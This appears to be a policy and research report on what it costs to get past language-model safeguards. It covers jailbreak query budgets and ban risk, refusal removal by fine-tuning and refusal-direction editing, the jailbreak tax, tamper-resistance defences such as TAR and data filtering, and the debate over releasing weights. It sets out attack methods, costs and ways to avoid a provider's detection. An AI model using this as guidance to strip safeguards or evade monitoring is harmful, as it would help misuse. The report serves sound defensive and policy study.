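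These early classifiers are now out of date. Anthropic deployed classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced several layers of protection with ChatGPT Agent that July. Timm and colleagues credit more than a year of such work for both companies' strong results in 2026.

### Counting queries instead of dollars

A query may cost a cent or two, but it also gives the provider a chance to notice the attacker. *Fair ASR* argues for counting queries partly because repeated harmful prompts can lead to warnings, restrictions or a suspended account. FAR.AI's formula has no term for this risk.

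To add the cost of account bans to the worked example, we assume that each query has a 1 in 500 chance of getting the account banned and that a new account costs $100. Both figures are invented.

| | Queries | Query fees | Accounts lost | Cost of new accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With screening | 1,750 | $35 | 3.5 | $350 | $385 |
| Without screening | 10,300 | $206 | 20.6 | $2,060 | $2,266 |

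The bans cost ten times as much as the queries. On these assumptions, a provider could raise an attacker's costs more by detecting attacks sooner than by charging higher fees, which honest customers would also pay. As with hosted fine-tuning, outsiders don't know the real chance of a ban.

Attack methods can also rank differently by dollar cost than by number of queries. In *Fair ASR*, the method that needed the fewest queries to the target averaged 3.9 per request across five models and succeeded on 98.7% of requests, after first making many calls to a helper model. Another method used no helper, but it averaged 42.5 queries to the target and succeeded on 81.3% of requests. The first method may need more computing, but an attacker can run the helper on their own machine, where the target's provider can't see the calls. If the main danger is being noticed, the first method is the better choice,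 even if its computing costs more.

The ranking of jailbreak methods can change with the number of queries allowed. On Llama 3.1 8B, one method succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five queries, and a rival succeeded on 43.5%. Within 100 queries, the first method succeeded on 91.5% and the rival on 96.0%. The better choice therefore depends on whether an attacker expects a ban after a few attempts or can keep trying. These tests started a new search for each request, so they don't measure how many queries it takes to find a universal jailbreak that the attacker can reuse.

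Some public comparisons now state how many attempts they allow. The AI security company Gray Swan allows 15 in its tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure, which would not show up in a success rate for a single attempt.

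### Patches and expiry

A jailbreak tends to become less useful when people share it, unlike an adapter for an open-weight model, because providers watch for prompts that circulate publicly and block them. FAR.AI therefore expected exact copies of published jailbreaks to work less well, and adapted their ideas instead of reusing the text. It also gave the companies its full results before publication, so the prices it measured in July 2026 may have started to go out of date before they became public.

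Fixing a jailbreak can disrupt service for ordinary customers, who lost access to Claude Fable 5 for almost three weeks in 2026. Anthropic released the model on 9 June, and the US government restricted access three days later because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the restrictions, and the model returned for users worldwide the next day, with the jailbreak addressed. Whoever had the original jailbreak therefore lost it within weeks. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 about two weeks after the model returned and found no universal jailbreak, so its result applies to the repaired model.

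Providers can't respond to every jailbreak with that urgency, so they need a way to decide which to fix first. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a rating scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the draft gives scores from 0 to 3 for how easy a jailbreak is to find, how easy it is to use, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how much it adds to what the attacker could already do. The last of these counts most. So a $24 jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools would matter less than a $10,000 one that gives an attacker the full abilities of an unprotected model.

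Repeated patches can make lasting access expensive, because an attacker has to search for a new jailbreak after each one. The median expected cost of finding a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 is $164. If each new search cost the same, a year of searches would cost $1,968 with monthly patches and $8,528 with weekly ones. Removing the refusals from Kimi K2.5 was a one-time cost of under $500. But an attacker who needs only an afternoon of answers pays for a single search, and a patch the following week would come too late to stop them.

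## After removal: what the model can still do and what it costs to run

Removing a model's refusals gives an attacker only the abilities the model already had, minus any that the removal damaged. Those abilities can be limited, as they were with Kimi K3. *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback.'* (Callahan, 2026), an article on Forkast, reports that AISI and its American counterpart tested the model in July 2026 and found that it helped with cyberattacks as released, so an attacker had no refusals to remove for that purpose. But K3 completed none of 41 tasks that required running the attacker's own code on a target system, while top American models completed 20. In a simulated network attack with 32 steps and no defenders, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models. These results are preliminary, with wide margins of error.

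*A Few Steps Further* (2026), a study of defences against fine-tuning, defines the attacker's goal as a model that complies with harmful requests and keeps its general ability. The attacker also has to be able to run the model, which for the largest open models can cost far more than removing the refusals.

### The safety gap

FAR.AI built software that removes an open-weight model's refusals and tests the model before and after. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) used it on two model families, both now about two years old: Meta's Llama 3 (1 to 405 billion weights) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion). They fine-tuned each model with an adapter on 51 harmful examples. They also tried refusal-direction editing, which worked on all but the smallest Qwen model and the largest Llama.

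They measured knowledge with nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge that an attacker would need. The software looks at which answer the model considers most likely, so it gets a result even from a model that is about to refuse. To measure willingness, the team sent 1,111 openly harmful requests and had another language model judge the replies. They then multiplied the two results:

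*effective dangerous capability = share of knowledge questions answered correctly × share of harmful requests answered*

The safety gap is this number for the stripped model minus the same number for the original. These are the biology results for Llama 3 after fine-tuning:

| Weights | Knowledge after removal | Harmful requests answered before | Answered after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
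| 1 billion | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 67% | 3% | 70% | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.53 |
| 70 billion | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.65 |

Removing the refusals hardly changed knowledge scores. The largest model got 85% of the questions right both before and after, which suggests that Meta's safety training had made the model refuse more requests without reducing its knowledge.

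Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models grow. That is true between the smallest and largest models in the table, but not at every step. The model with 70 billion weights has a smaller gap than the one with 8 billion because it already answered 18% of the harmful requests before anyone changed it. An earlier version of the same size answered 39%, and its gap was only 0.34.

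The Qwen results show that the gap depends on how well the original model refused as well as on what the stripped model can do. The smallest Qwen model answered 74% of the harmful biology requests as released, and fine-tuning made it less knowledgeable and less compliant, so its gap was negative (−0.15). The gap was 0.62 at 32 billion weights and 0.60 at 72 billion. Much of this growth came from the larger originals refusing more often. A developer who improves refusal training therefore widens the gap without making the stripped model more dangerous. The stripped model's own score is more useful for judging the danger. In the Llama family, that score roughly doubled between the smallest and largest models, from 0.33 to 0.68.

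Even that score is crude. A model that knew nothing but guessed on every four-option question would score 0.25. After refusal-direction editing, the Llama model with 8 billion weights scored 0.73, above the fine-tuned model with 405 billion, though few people would consider it the greater threat. The smaller model answered nearly every request, while the larger one still failed to answer a fifth of them.

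In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), Dombrowski and colleagues measured knowledge on harmless questions, and they acknowledge that their score is too high if models do worse on harmful ones. They also note that the score could be too low, because their small datasets may not bring out everything a model can do.

### The jailbreak tax

A jailbroken model may answer a request badly that it could have answered well. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss its name and a definition:

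*jailbreak tax = (accuracy without safeguards − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ accuracy without safeguards*

Accuracy when jailbroken doesn't count refusals, so the tax measures only the quality of the answers the model gives. If a model is right in 80% of its answers without safeguards and 60% when jailbroken, the tax is 25%.

Checking whether instructions for a weapon are correct is hard, and publishing the test is risky. The researchers therefore made models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama models to refuse questions on mathematics or biology, then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers and graded them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, they reworded school mathematics problems to sound dangerous, which triggered the model's existing refusals.

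The worst jailbreak cut accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. The Llama model with 70 billion weights normally solved 94% of school math problems, so a loss of that size would leave it solving about 8%. Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, and how often a jailbreak got the model to answer did not reliably predict how accurate the answers were. The loss reached 26% on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Losses were not consistently larger on harder problems, and they were similar for Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights.

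A year later, Anthropic's researchers reached a different conclusion about stronger models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of harmless biology and science questions. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it could reason at length.

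The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Nikolić and colleagues compared sizes within one generation of Llama, whereas Anthropic compared models released at different times and with different levels of ability. In addition, 19 of Anthropic's 28 jailbreaks disguised the request in a code, and Haiku 4.5 could not read some of the codes that a stronger model could. Part of the tax therefore came from the model failing to understand the question. That part disappears as models improve, but we can infer little from this about attacks that leave the question readable.

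An average over 28 jailbreaks may also be the wrong measure, because an attacker needs only one that gets past the provider's filters and still gives good answers. Most of the 28 didn't get past Anthropic's current filters, but the strongest usually did, and it lowered Opus 4.6's accuracy by just 2%. AISI also found that its jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those from a similar model without safeguards. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on this loss of accuracy when they argue that a model is safe.

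Jailbreaks may continue to reduce performance for longer on complicated work. Across all five models, the loss averaged 12.0% on the test that relied most on memory and 21.8% on the one that needed the most reasoning. In an early experiment on a task with many steps, some of the jailbreaks cut the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by 40% on average. Anthropic tested only its own models and used only harmless questions.

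### Damage from changing the weights

Someone with the weights can avoid most of this loss of accuracy. In tests by Nikolić and colleagues, fine-tuning was among the attacks that largely preserved accuracy. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) measured general knowledge in six models with 8 to 32 billion weights before and after refusal-direction editing. The largest change was a drop from 74.7% to 72.6%, and four of the six models scored slightly higher after the edit.

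Knowledge tests can miss damage to other abilities. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compared several ways of making such edits on small models and found that mathematics suffered most. The effect depended heavily on the method and the model, ranging from a gain of 1.5 percentage points, which is close to the margin of error, to a loss of 18.8 points, about a quarter of the model's original score. Two of the simpler methods reduced scores by less than 0.3 points on average across three models.

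Fine-tuning on a small set of examples can also make answers worse in ways that multiple-choice tests don't measure. Dombrowski and colleagues had a language model grade answers to 100 harmless trivia questions. The score of the Llama model with 8 billion weights fell from 93% to 70% after fine-tuning on the harmful examples, but only to 92% after direct editing. The largest Llama model lost only 5 points from fine-tuning. Larger models seem to get worse by less after this kind of training, though the evidence covers only two model families.

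A model undamaged by the removal of its safety training can still be bad at the tasks it no longer refuses. Young's 2026 paper cites an experiment in which a direct edit raised the share of unsafe requests a model complied with from 10% to 47%, while its score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

### Training a model to be more dangerous

If a model lacks an ability the attacker needs after its safety training is removed, the attacker can try to train that ability into it. OpenAI studied this before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) first trained a nearly finished version of the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model's scores on general tests held steady. They then trained it further in biology and in cybersecurity, using OpenAI's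 own best methods, to see how dangerous a capable adversary could make it.

For biology, they gave the model a web browser and trained it on specialist material, including some that a beginner could not have put together. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 practice hacking challenges. They compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields, and those of the best open models of the time from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

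In biology, the trained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. It was generally the strongest open model, but on most of OpenAI's tests another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss as released. OpenAI did not give the rival models the same training, so the comparison probably understates what an attacker could do with them.

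In cybersecurity, the extra training improved the model's results on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error, and no version did better than o3. None of the models completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Removing refusals could not help, because gpt-oss had never refused these tests. Wallace and colleagues blame general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and giving up too early on promising approaches, which training on a few hundred hacking challenges did not fix. They estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but would risk detection on someone else's live system.

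OpenAI did not publish what any of this cost. Wallace and colleagues only describe the adversary they had in mind, who has specialist staff, training software and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars. People sometimes read this as the price of the experiment, but it is an assumption about the attacker. It does show how different the two jobs are:

| | Removing refusals | Adding ability |
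|---|---|---|
| What the model learns | To answer | To do something it could not do, or did badly |
| Computing | Under $500 for Kimi K2.5 | $1 million or more in OpenAI's scenario |
| Other needs | A small set of examples, or only test requests | Specialist data, practice tasks, experienced engineers |
| Result | Reliable on most models tested | Some gain in biology, almost none in cybersecurity |

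At $2 per processor-hour, $1 million would rent 1,000 processors for about three weeks. That is at least 2,000 times the price of removing K2.5's refusals, and spending it would not necessarily produce a dangerous model. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to undoing the refusal training and to the browser. On one set of questions about biological threats, gpt-oss had scored zero because it refused to answer, and after training it scored above the level of human experts. Removing the refusals, the cheaper step, therefore accounted for a good part of the gain, although the paper does not give separate prices for the two steps.

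OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, the company's summary of 5 August 2025, says that these results contributed to its decision to release the model. The comparisons are now dated because open models have improved. By July 2026, according to Callahan, Kimi K3 had scored 32% on a test of writing exploits, compared with 24% for the previous best open model and roughly 76% for top closed American models. Users of open models got this improvement without paying for any extra training.

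### Twenty processors for Kimi K3

To run Kimi K3 at a useful speed, a user has to hold its whole 1.56 TB file in the memory of graphics processors. An H100, a common data-centre processor, has 80 GB:

- processors needed: 1,560 GB ÷ 80 GB = 19.5, so 20
- rent: 20 × $2 an hour = $40 an hour

The $2 hourly rent per processor is from December 2025, and rents change. Each 50-cent increase adds $10 to the hourly bill. The $40 bill is close to the earlier estimate of $43 for 12 of the larger H200s.

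Twenty processors is the bare minimum. They hold 1,600 GB, which leaves only 40 GB for everything else, including the text the model is working on. Since these processors usually come in machines of eight, a user would probably rent three machines, or 24 processors, for $48 an hour. A month of continuous use would cost $34,560.

Compressing the model further would reduce the number of processors needed, but Moonshot AI has already done most of what is possible. The file is 1.56 TB for 2.8 trillion weights, or about 4.5 bits per weight. At the usual 16 bits, the model would take up 5.6 TB and fill the memory of 70 processors. Compressing it to 2 bits per weight would reduce the number to nine, probably with some loss of quality.

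Like its predecessor K2.5, K3 uses only a small part of its weights at each step. This reduces the computing needed but not the memory, because the next step may use a different part. A single user therefore pays for 20 processors that sit mostly idle.

For a few questions, the rent is affordable: five hours would cost $240. For long tasks it can easily exceed the price of removing refusals. In the government test on the simulated network, one in ten of K3's attempts reached the end within a limit of 100 million tokens. Suppose the three machines process 1,000 tokens a second, counting both what the model reads and what it writes (an invented speed), and each attempt uses the full limit:

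- time per attempt: 100,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours
- rent per attempt: 27.8 hours × $48 = about $1,330
- rent per success: $1,330 ÷ 10% = about $13,300

A faster set-up or shorter attempts would reduce the cost, as would running several attempts at once on the same machines. But a weaker model that succeeds half as often costs twice as much per success. Removing K2.5's refusals cost $500, less than half the cost of one such attempt.

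### Sharing a large model or choosing a small one

A hosting company can spread the rent over many customers by loading one copy of the model, answering their requests together and charging each customer by the token. If 50 customers (another invented number) kept the three machines busy at once, each one's share of the $48 hourly rent would be 96 cents.

Hosting restores some of the provider's control, and many hosts will offer only the original model. Someone who wants an altered version has to find a host that accepts customers' own weights or adapters, or else rent bare processors and run the model themselves. The company renting out the processors doesn't normally inspect what the model writes. A K3 customer might not need an altered version for cyberattacks, though, because the original readily helped the government testers.

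The other way to save money is to use a smaller model. The table shows the minimum hardware needed to hold the weights alone, priced at the same $2 an hour.

| Model | Memory for the weights | 80 GB processors | Hourly rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 16 bits per weight | 16 GB | 1 | $2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 16 bits | 140 GB | 2 | $4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 8 bits | 405 GB | 6 | $12 |
| Kimi K3, as released | 1,560 GB | 20 | $40 |

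Many small models can run without rented hardware. For his 2025 comparison, Young compressed the models to 8 bits per weight and ran the ability tests on workstation cards with 16 GB of memory. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 32 billion weights takes up 16 GB and fits on a 24 GB gaming card, so someone who already owns the card pays only for electricity.

Using a somewhat smaller model lowers scores on the knowledge questions only slightly. Before any change, the Qwen model with 32 billion weights answered 81% of the biology questions correctly, compared with 84% for the one with 72 billion. The loss is greater for even smaller models, and it varies by subject. The Llama model with 8 billion weights scored 73% in biology and 46% in computer security, while the largest Llama scored 85% and 62%.

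Answering a multiple-choice question with four options is much easier than carrying out an attack, and small models fall further behind larger ones when they have to carry out the task. Young's 2026 paper cites a study in which edited coding models agreed to plant security flaws in software, but their size limited how often they succeeded.

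## Can developers make removal expensive?

A developer who publishes a model's weights can make misuse require more computing, examples or skill only by changing the model before release. A safeguard's tamper resistance is how much further training or editing it can withstand. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the work "sufficiently onerous".

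### Steps, examples and tokens

Papers on tamper resistance usually report how many training steps a safeguard survived. Each step adjusts the model's weights once, using one batch of text. Some papers count examples or tokens instead, and the counts don't convert at a fixed rate because batches differ in size. In *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026), a framework for comparing defences, a 500-step attack covers at most 8.2 million tokens. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) ran for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which is 20 times as many steps but 37 times as much text.

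Researchers also have to decide what counts as a failed safeguard. For refusals, they use the attack success rate. For dangerous knowledge, many use WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of harmless multiple-choice questions on subjects close to weapons work. Random guessing scores about 25%, so a safeguard that hides knowledge is working if the model's score stays near 25% while the attacker trains it. A ruined model would also score about 25%, so a fair test must also measure general ability.

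### Rehearsing the attack

The best-known defence of 2024 was TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) describe in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They first suppressed a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject with an existing method, which fine-tuning alone could easily reverse. Then they rehearsed the attack. In each of 750 rounds, the software simulated a short fine-tuning attack, measured how much dangerous ability the attacked model had, and adjusted the original weights so that such attacks would achieve less. The goal was to

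*find the weights that minimise a × (dangerous ability after a simulated attack) + b × (loss of ordinary ability)*

where a and b set the balance between safety and usefulness.

When the team tried to maximise the attacker's training error, the error rose sharply for the first few steps of an attack and then fell back, so a patient attacker would still have succeeded. Making the attacked model as uncertain as possible about the next word worked better, because it held the attack back throughout.

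The team tested TAR on Llama 3 8B with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The first three columns of figures show scores on the WMDP questions, and the last shows general knowledge.

| Subject | No defence | TAR, before attack | TAR, average after attack | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
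| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

With four other defences, the biology score rose back above 61% after the same attacks, so TAR was a real advance. But it also lowered the model's general knowledge score by an average of 10.6 points, a loss few developers would accept in a commercial release. TAR's resistance to low-rank adapters varied.

TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, a model trained with the refusal version of TAR gave harmful answers to 63.9% of test requests, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training.

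### Four months later

TAR appeared in August 2024. By December, Qi, Wei and colleagues had retested it in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), along with RepNoise, another defence, which trains a model to turn its internal signals for harmful requests into noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

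Qi and colleagues used the developers' own published models and tried only the kinds of attack that the developers claimed to resist. For RepNoise they also used the same code and data. The original test had no randomness, so every run of an attack was identical. When Qi and colleagues allowed ordinary randomness and repeated the attack, both defences failed in some runs. Other small changes to the test also made the defences look much weaker.

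An attacker can repeat a run as often as their budget allows and keep the best result. A defence that holds four times out of five therefore raises the expected amount of computing only fivefold, and the total is still very small. The resistance claimed for TAR has fallen from 5,000 steps of fine-tuning in an earlier version of the paper, as quoted by Qi and colleagues, to "hundreds of steps" in a later version.

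Dahlgren and Muhamed found a different weakness in TAR. They measure a model every 100 steps during an attack and multiply two numbers:

*tamper resistance score = share of WMDP biology questions answered wrongly × average score on general tests*

They then average this over the whole attack, so a model that holds for 400 steps gets more credit than one that fails after 50. The model with TAR scored 0.145, the lowest of 11, while a similar Llama model with no special defence scored 0.316. The TAR model had a high safety score, 0.917, but scored only 0.144 for general ability. Those figures imply that it answered only about 8% of the biology questions correctly, far fewer than by guessing, so it had probably stopped giving usable answers to most questions.

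That outcome partly helps the defender, since a broken model is of little use to an attacker. But TAR had already reduced the model's general knowledge before any attack, which hurts honest users. The ranking is also a poor guide to what an attack costs. Qwen3 1.7B, a small model with no tamper defence, came second, and a model can score well simply because it never knew much biology.

### Leaving the knowledge out

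TAR is designed to hide knowledge that a model already has. O'Brien and colleagues, from AISI and the research group EleutherAI, instead kept such knowledge out of the model by filtering its training text. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats.

Reading hundreds of millions of documents closely would cost too much, so the team filtered them in two stages. Software first searched each document for a list of specialist terms. About 92% of the main training documents had fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. A small classifier could then read the rest and decide which to remove. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had flagged, or 8.4% of the main training documents.

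The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 processors, or 2,880 GPU-hours, which is less than 1% of the computing used to train the model. At $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost $5,760. Filtering is therefore cheap when done before training, but a developer who finds a gap in the filter afterward may have to train the model again, which costs far more.

The filtered models did about as well as the ordinary one on general tests. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology with four fine-tuning runs, two that changed every weight and two that trained adapters. The models resisted throughout the 10,000 steps. Earlier defences that researchers add after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps, and one of them, circuit breaking, quickly stopped working even when the team fine-tuned the model on harmless encyclopaedia text. The team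 left TAR out of the comparison because it takes a lot of compute and is delicate to run.

The models are small and weak by current standards, and the tests cover one subject, mostly with multiple-choice questions. The team took some care over those questions after finding that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the standard set. They also tried to strengthen the models' ignorance by training them on deliberately false biology, but this often raised their test scores.

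Filtering has two larger limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt, for example from a scientific paper. Circuit breaking reduced this problem, but no combination of defences prevented it when the researchers also fine-tuned the model. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person can find it too, so the model adds little. This is a good answer for isolated facts, but a weaker one for material that a novice could find without understanding it.

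Filtering also doesn't protect refusals. Removing toxic or generally harmful text from the training data has not reliably made models harder to corrupt, perhaps because being rude or agreeing to a bad request takes no specialist knowledge. Casper and colleagues, who include the two lead researchers of *Deep Ignorance*, conclude that filtering works for whole fields of science but not for refusals or narrower scientific topics. They also cite OpenAI's finding that one version of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss. Cybersecurity is especially hard to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

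### What 305 million tokens cost

O'Brien and colleagues report that their attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 processors. Assuming that this is the time for one run, and using the $3.60 an hour that the Kimi K2.5 experimenter paid for the same type of processor:

- computing: 17 hours × 2 processors = 34 GPU-hours
- rent: 34 × $3.60 = about $122

If the 17 hours covered all four runs, each cost about $31. The models' safeguards had not been broken when the runs ended, so breaking them would cost more, but nobody knows how much more. For comparison, Volkov removed the refusals from a slightly larger model for less than 50 cents. Filtering made the attacker's computing at least 60 times as expensive, and perhaps more than 240 times, though the attacker's task was also harder than removing refusals.

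At the same rate of tokens per hour, the 500-step attack in *TamperTest* would take 0.9 GPU-hours and cost about $3. A defence that withstands 500 steps therefore adds about $3 to the cost of an attack.

Even $122 deters very few people. O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not a large amount, and that someone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the main obstacle to be obtaining the examples. Restoring missing knowledge takes a large body of accurate specialist text. The 305 million tokens were two passes through 24,453 scientific documents. By contrast, 50 or 100 short examples may be enough to undo refusals.

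The WMDP team reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests. That sum covers three subjects and includes the test questions, so the biology texts alone cost less. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that producing good training data would probably take a good deal of expert time and potentially tens of thousands of dollars. This is an informed guess, and they acknowledge that nobody yet understands how data quality affects the attack's success. An attacker who found a suitable collection ready-made would avoid that cost.

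### Attackers choose the cheapest method

A defence against one kind of attack may simply send the attacker to another:

*price to the attacker = the cost of the cheapest method that works*

Volkov's direct edit of Llama 3 70B took 30 minutes of processor time, or about $1.70. A defence that makes fine-tuning more expensive but doesn't affect editing would leave that cost unchanged.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested this on TAR and on SEAM, a 2025 defence that links harmful training to the model's other abilities, so that an attacker who fine-tunes it for harm also makes it less capable. They used two well-known, low-cost methods that need no training, refusal-direction editing and a technique applied while the model replies. Editing did most of the damage. These are their results for it on Llama 3.1 8B, using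 three public sets of harmful requests:

| Defence | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

According to the paper's summary, the share of requests answered rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The 16% comes from TAR on a model with 1 billion weights, and the 96% from SEAM on AdvBench. TAR on HarmBench is an exception because it started at 29%.

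SEAM gave almost no protection against editing. TAR appears to have given some, but its figures are inconsistent. Its HarmBench figure is 33% in one table of the paper and 77% in another, for what should be the same search. Its BeaverTails figure is 83% rather than 26% in a separate experiment with the same model, possibly because the team trained the defence differently. TAR also reduced the model's score on a general knowledge test from 68.0% to 47.4%, so part of its apparent strength may come from making the model less capable.

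These success rates are high partly because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as answered if any version worked. An attacker using only one version would do worse. With the one version that had performed best on a separate set of requests, SEAM's rate was 84% on AdvBench but only 8% on HarmBench. Ten versions chosen the same way recovered, on average, 85% of the success achieved with all 96.

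The researchers also tried to defend against editing by simulating edits during training, much as TAR simulates fine-tuning. On Llama 3.1 8B, this lowered the success rate of editing from 99% to 65% but left fine-tuning as effective as before. Combining it with TAR lowered the success rate of fine-tuning to 43%, from 77% for the undefended model, and that of editing to 67%. No combination restored the original level of refusal. Kuo and colleagues conclude that simple methods will extract harmful knowledge as long as a model contains it, and that robust defences will have to remove the knowledge itself. They did not test a model trained on filtered data.

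### What delay is worth

A safeguard can be useful even if it doesn't hold forever. Qi and colleagues mention a common rating for home safes, which certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with a limited set of tools for 15 minutes. Buyers find the rating useful because they know what it covers. Qi and colleagues ask developers of model safeguards to limit their claims in the same way. They grant that even the defences they broke may still make removal harder for some attackers, such as casual users, who may well give up after one failed attempt.

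Someone who has downloaded a model has no time limit for removing its safeguards. They can wait for better methods, or for someone else to share a copy with the safeguards already removed. Delaying removal is most useful in the first weeks after a release, when defenders can use the new model to find and repair weaknesses that others would exploit.

The case for filtering is stronger. If the knowledge was never in the weights, the attacker has to find it, check it and teach it to the model, and better editing software doesn't help with any of those steps.

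### Help from AI agents

AI agents that can write and run code with little supervision could weaken both kinds of defence by reducing the skill an attacker needs. An agent could set up the training software, restart failed runs and compare the results. Agents would be particularly useful against the 2024 defences, which failed when researchers repeated attacks with small variations, because that is routine work.

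How much an agent saves depends on which part of the attack is expensive. The example below uses the computing costs calculated above and $20,000 for specialist data, which is at the low end of what O'Brien and colleagues suggest. The labour and agent costs are invented.

| Item | Defence that protects refusals | Filtered training data |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | $3 | $122 |
| Examples | $0 (public data) | $20,000 |
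| Engineer, 40 hours at $100 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Total | $4,003 | $24,122 |
| Total if an agent replaces the engineer for $200 | $203 | $20,322 |

The agent cuts the cost of the first attack by 95% but that of the second by only 16%. A defence that attackers need mainly engineering skill to overcome would therefore lose most of its value as agents improve, while one that requires rare knowledge to overcome would keep more of it.

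An agent might also supply the knowledge, by writing the specialist text or collecting it from published research. To write it, the agent would have to know the subject and be willing to help, so an attacker could ask it their questions directly instead of spending $20,000 to teach a weaker model the answers. Collecting published research is a more serious threat to filtering, because gathering and sorting papers takes less expertise than answering the questions.

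## The debate over releasing weights

No known method makes refusal training expensive to remove from a downloaded model, so companies and governments have to decide which models anyone should be able to download. Both sides of the debate accept that removal is cheap. Some conclude that developers should keep the weights of capable models private. Others answer that unprotected models are already easy to get, so one more release changes little.

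### From cheap removal to restricted release

The argument for restriction has four steps:

1. Anyone who has the weights can remove the refusal training for little money.
2. The developer cannot take the weights back.
3. External safeguards stay behind on the developer's servers.
4. A release therefore hands determined users a model without safeguards, and the developer should judge it as one.

Lermen and colleagues gave an early version of the argument against releasing weights in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B*, the post that announced their $200 result. They pointed out that fine-tuning costs orders of magnitude less than building a model, and that a safe open model would have to withstand every removal method anyone invents later. They granted that public weights make some safety research possible, but expected the harm from more capable models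 to outweigh that benefit. They told companies and policymakers that "if you can't limit the behavior, you need to limit the distribution".

The first step of the argument has held up well since 2023. Removing the safety training from even a model as large as Kimi K2.5 cost under $500. The main exception is dangerous knowledge that the developer filtered out of the training text. The low cost matters only if the model can do something harmful once its safety training is gone. Some models can be misused without removing it, as Kimi K3 can for cyberattacks.

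Hardly anyone disputes that a developer can postpone releasing a model's weights and still release them later, but can't correct the mistake of releasing them too early. Waiting has a downside too, since honest users go without the model in the meantime.

GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) announced in August 2026, illustrates the third step. According to a news report by Baptista and Chen, the company trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Only the training is in the weights.

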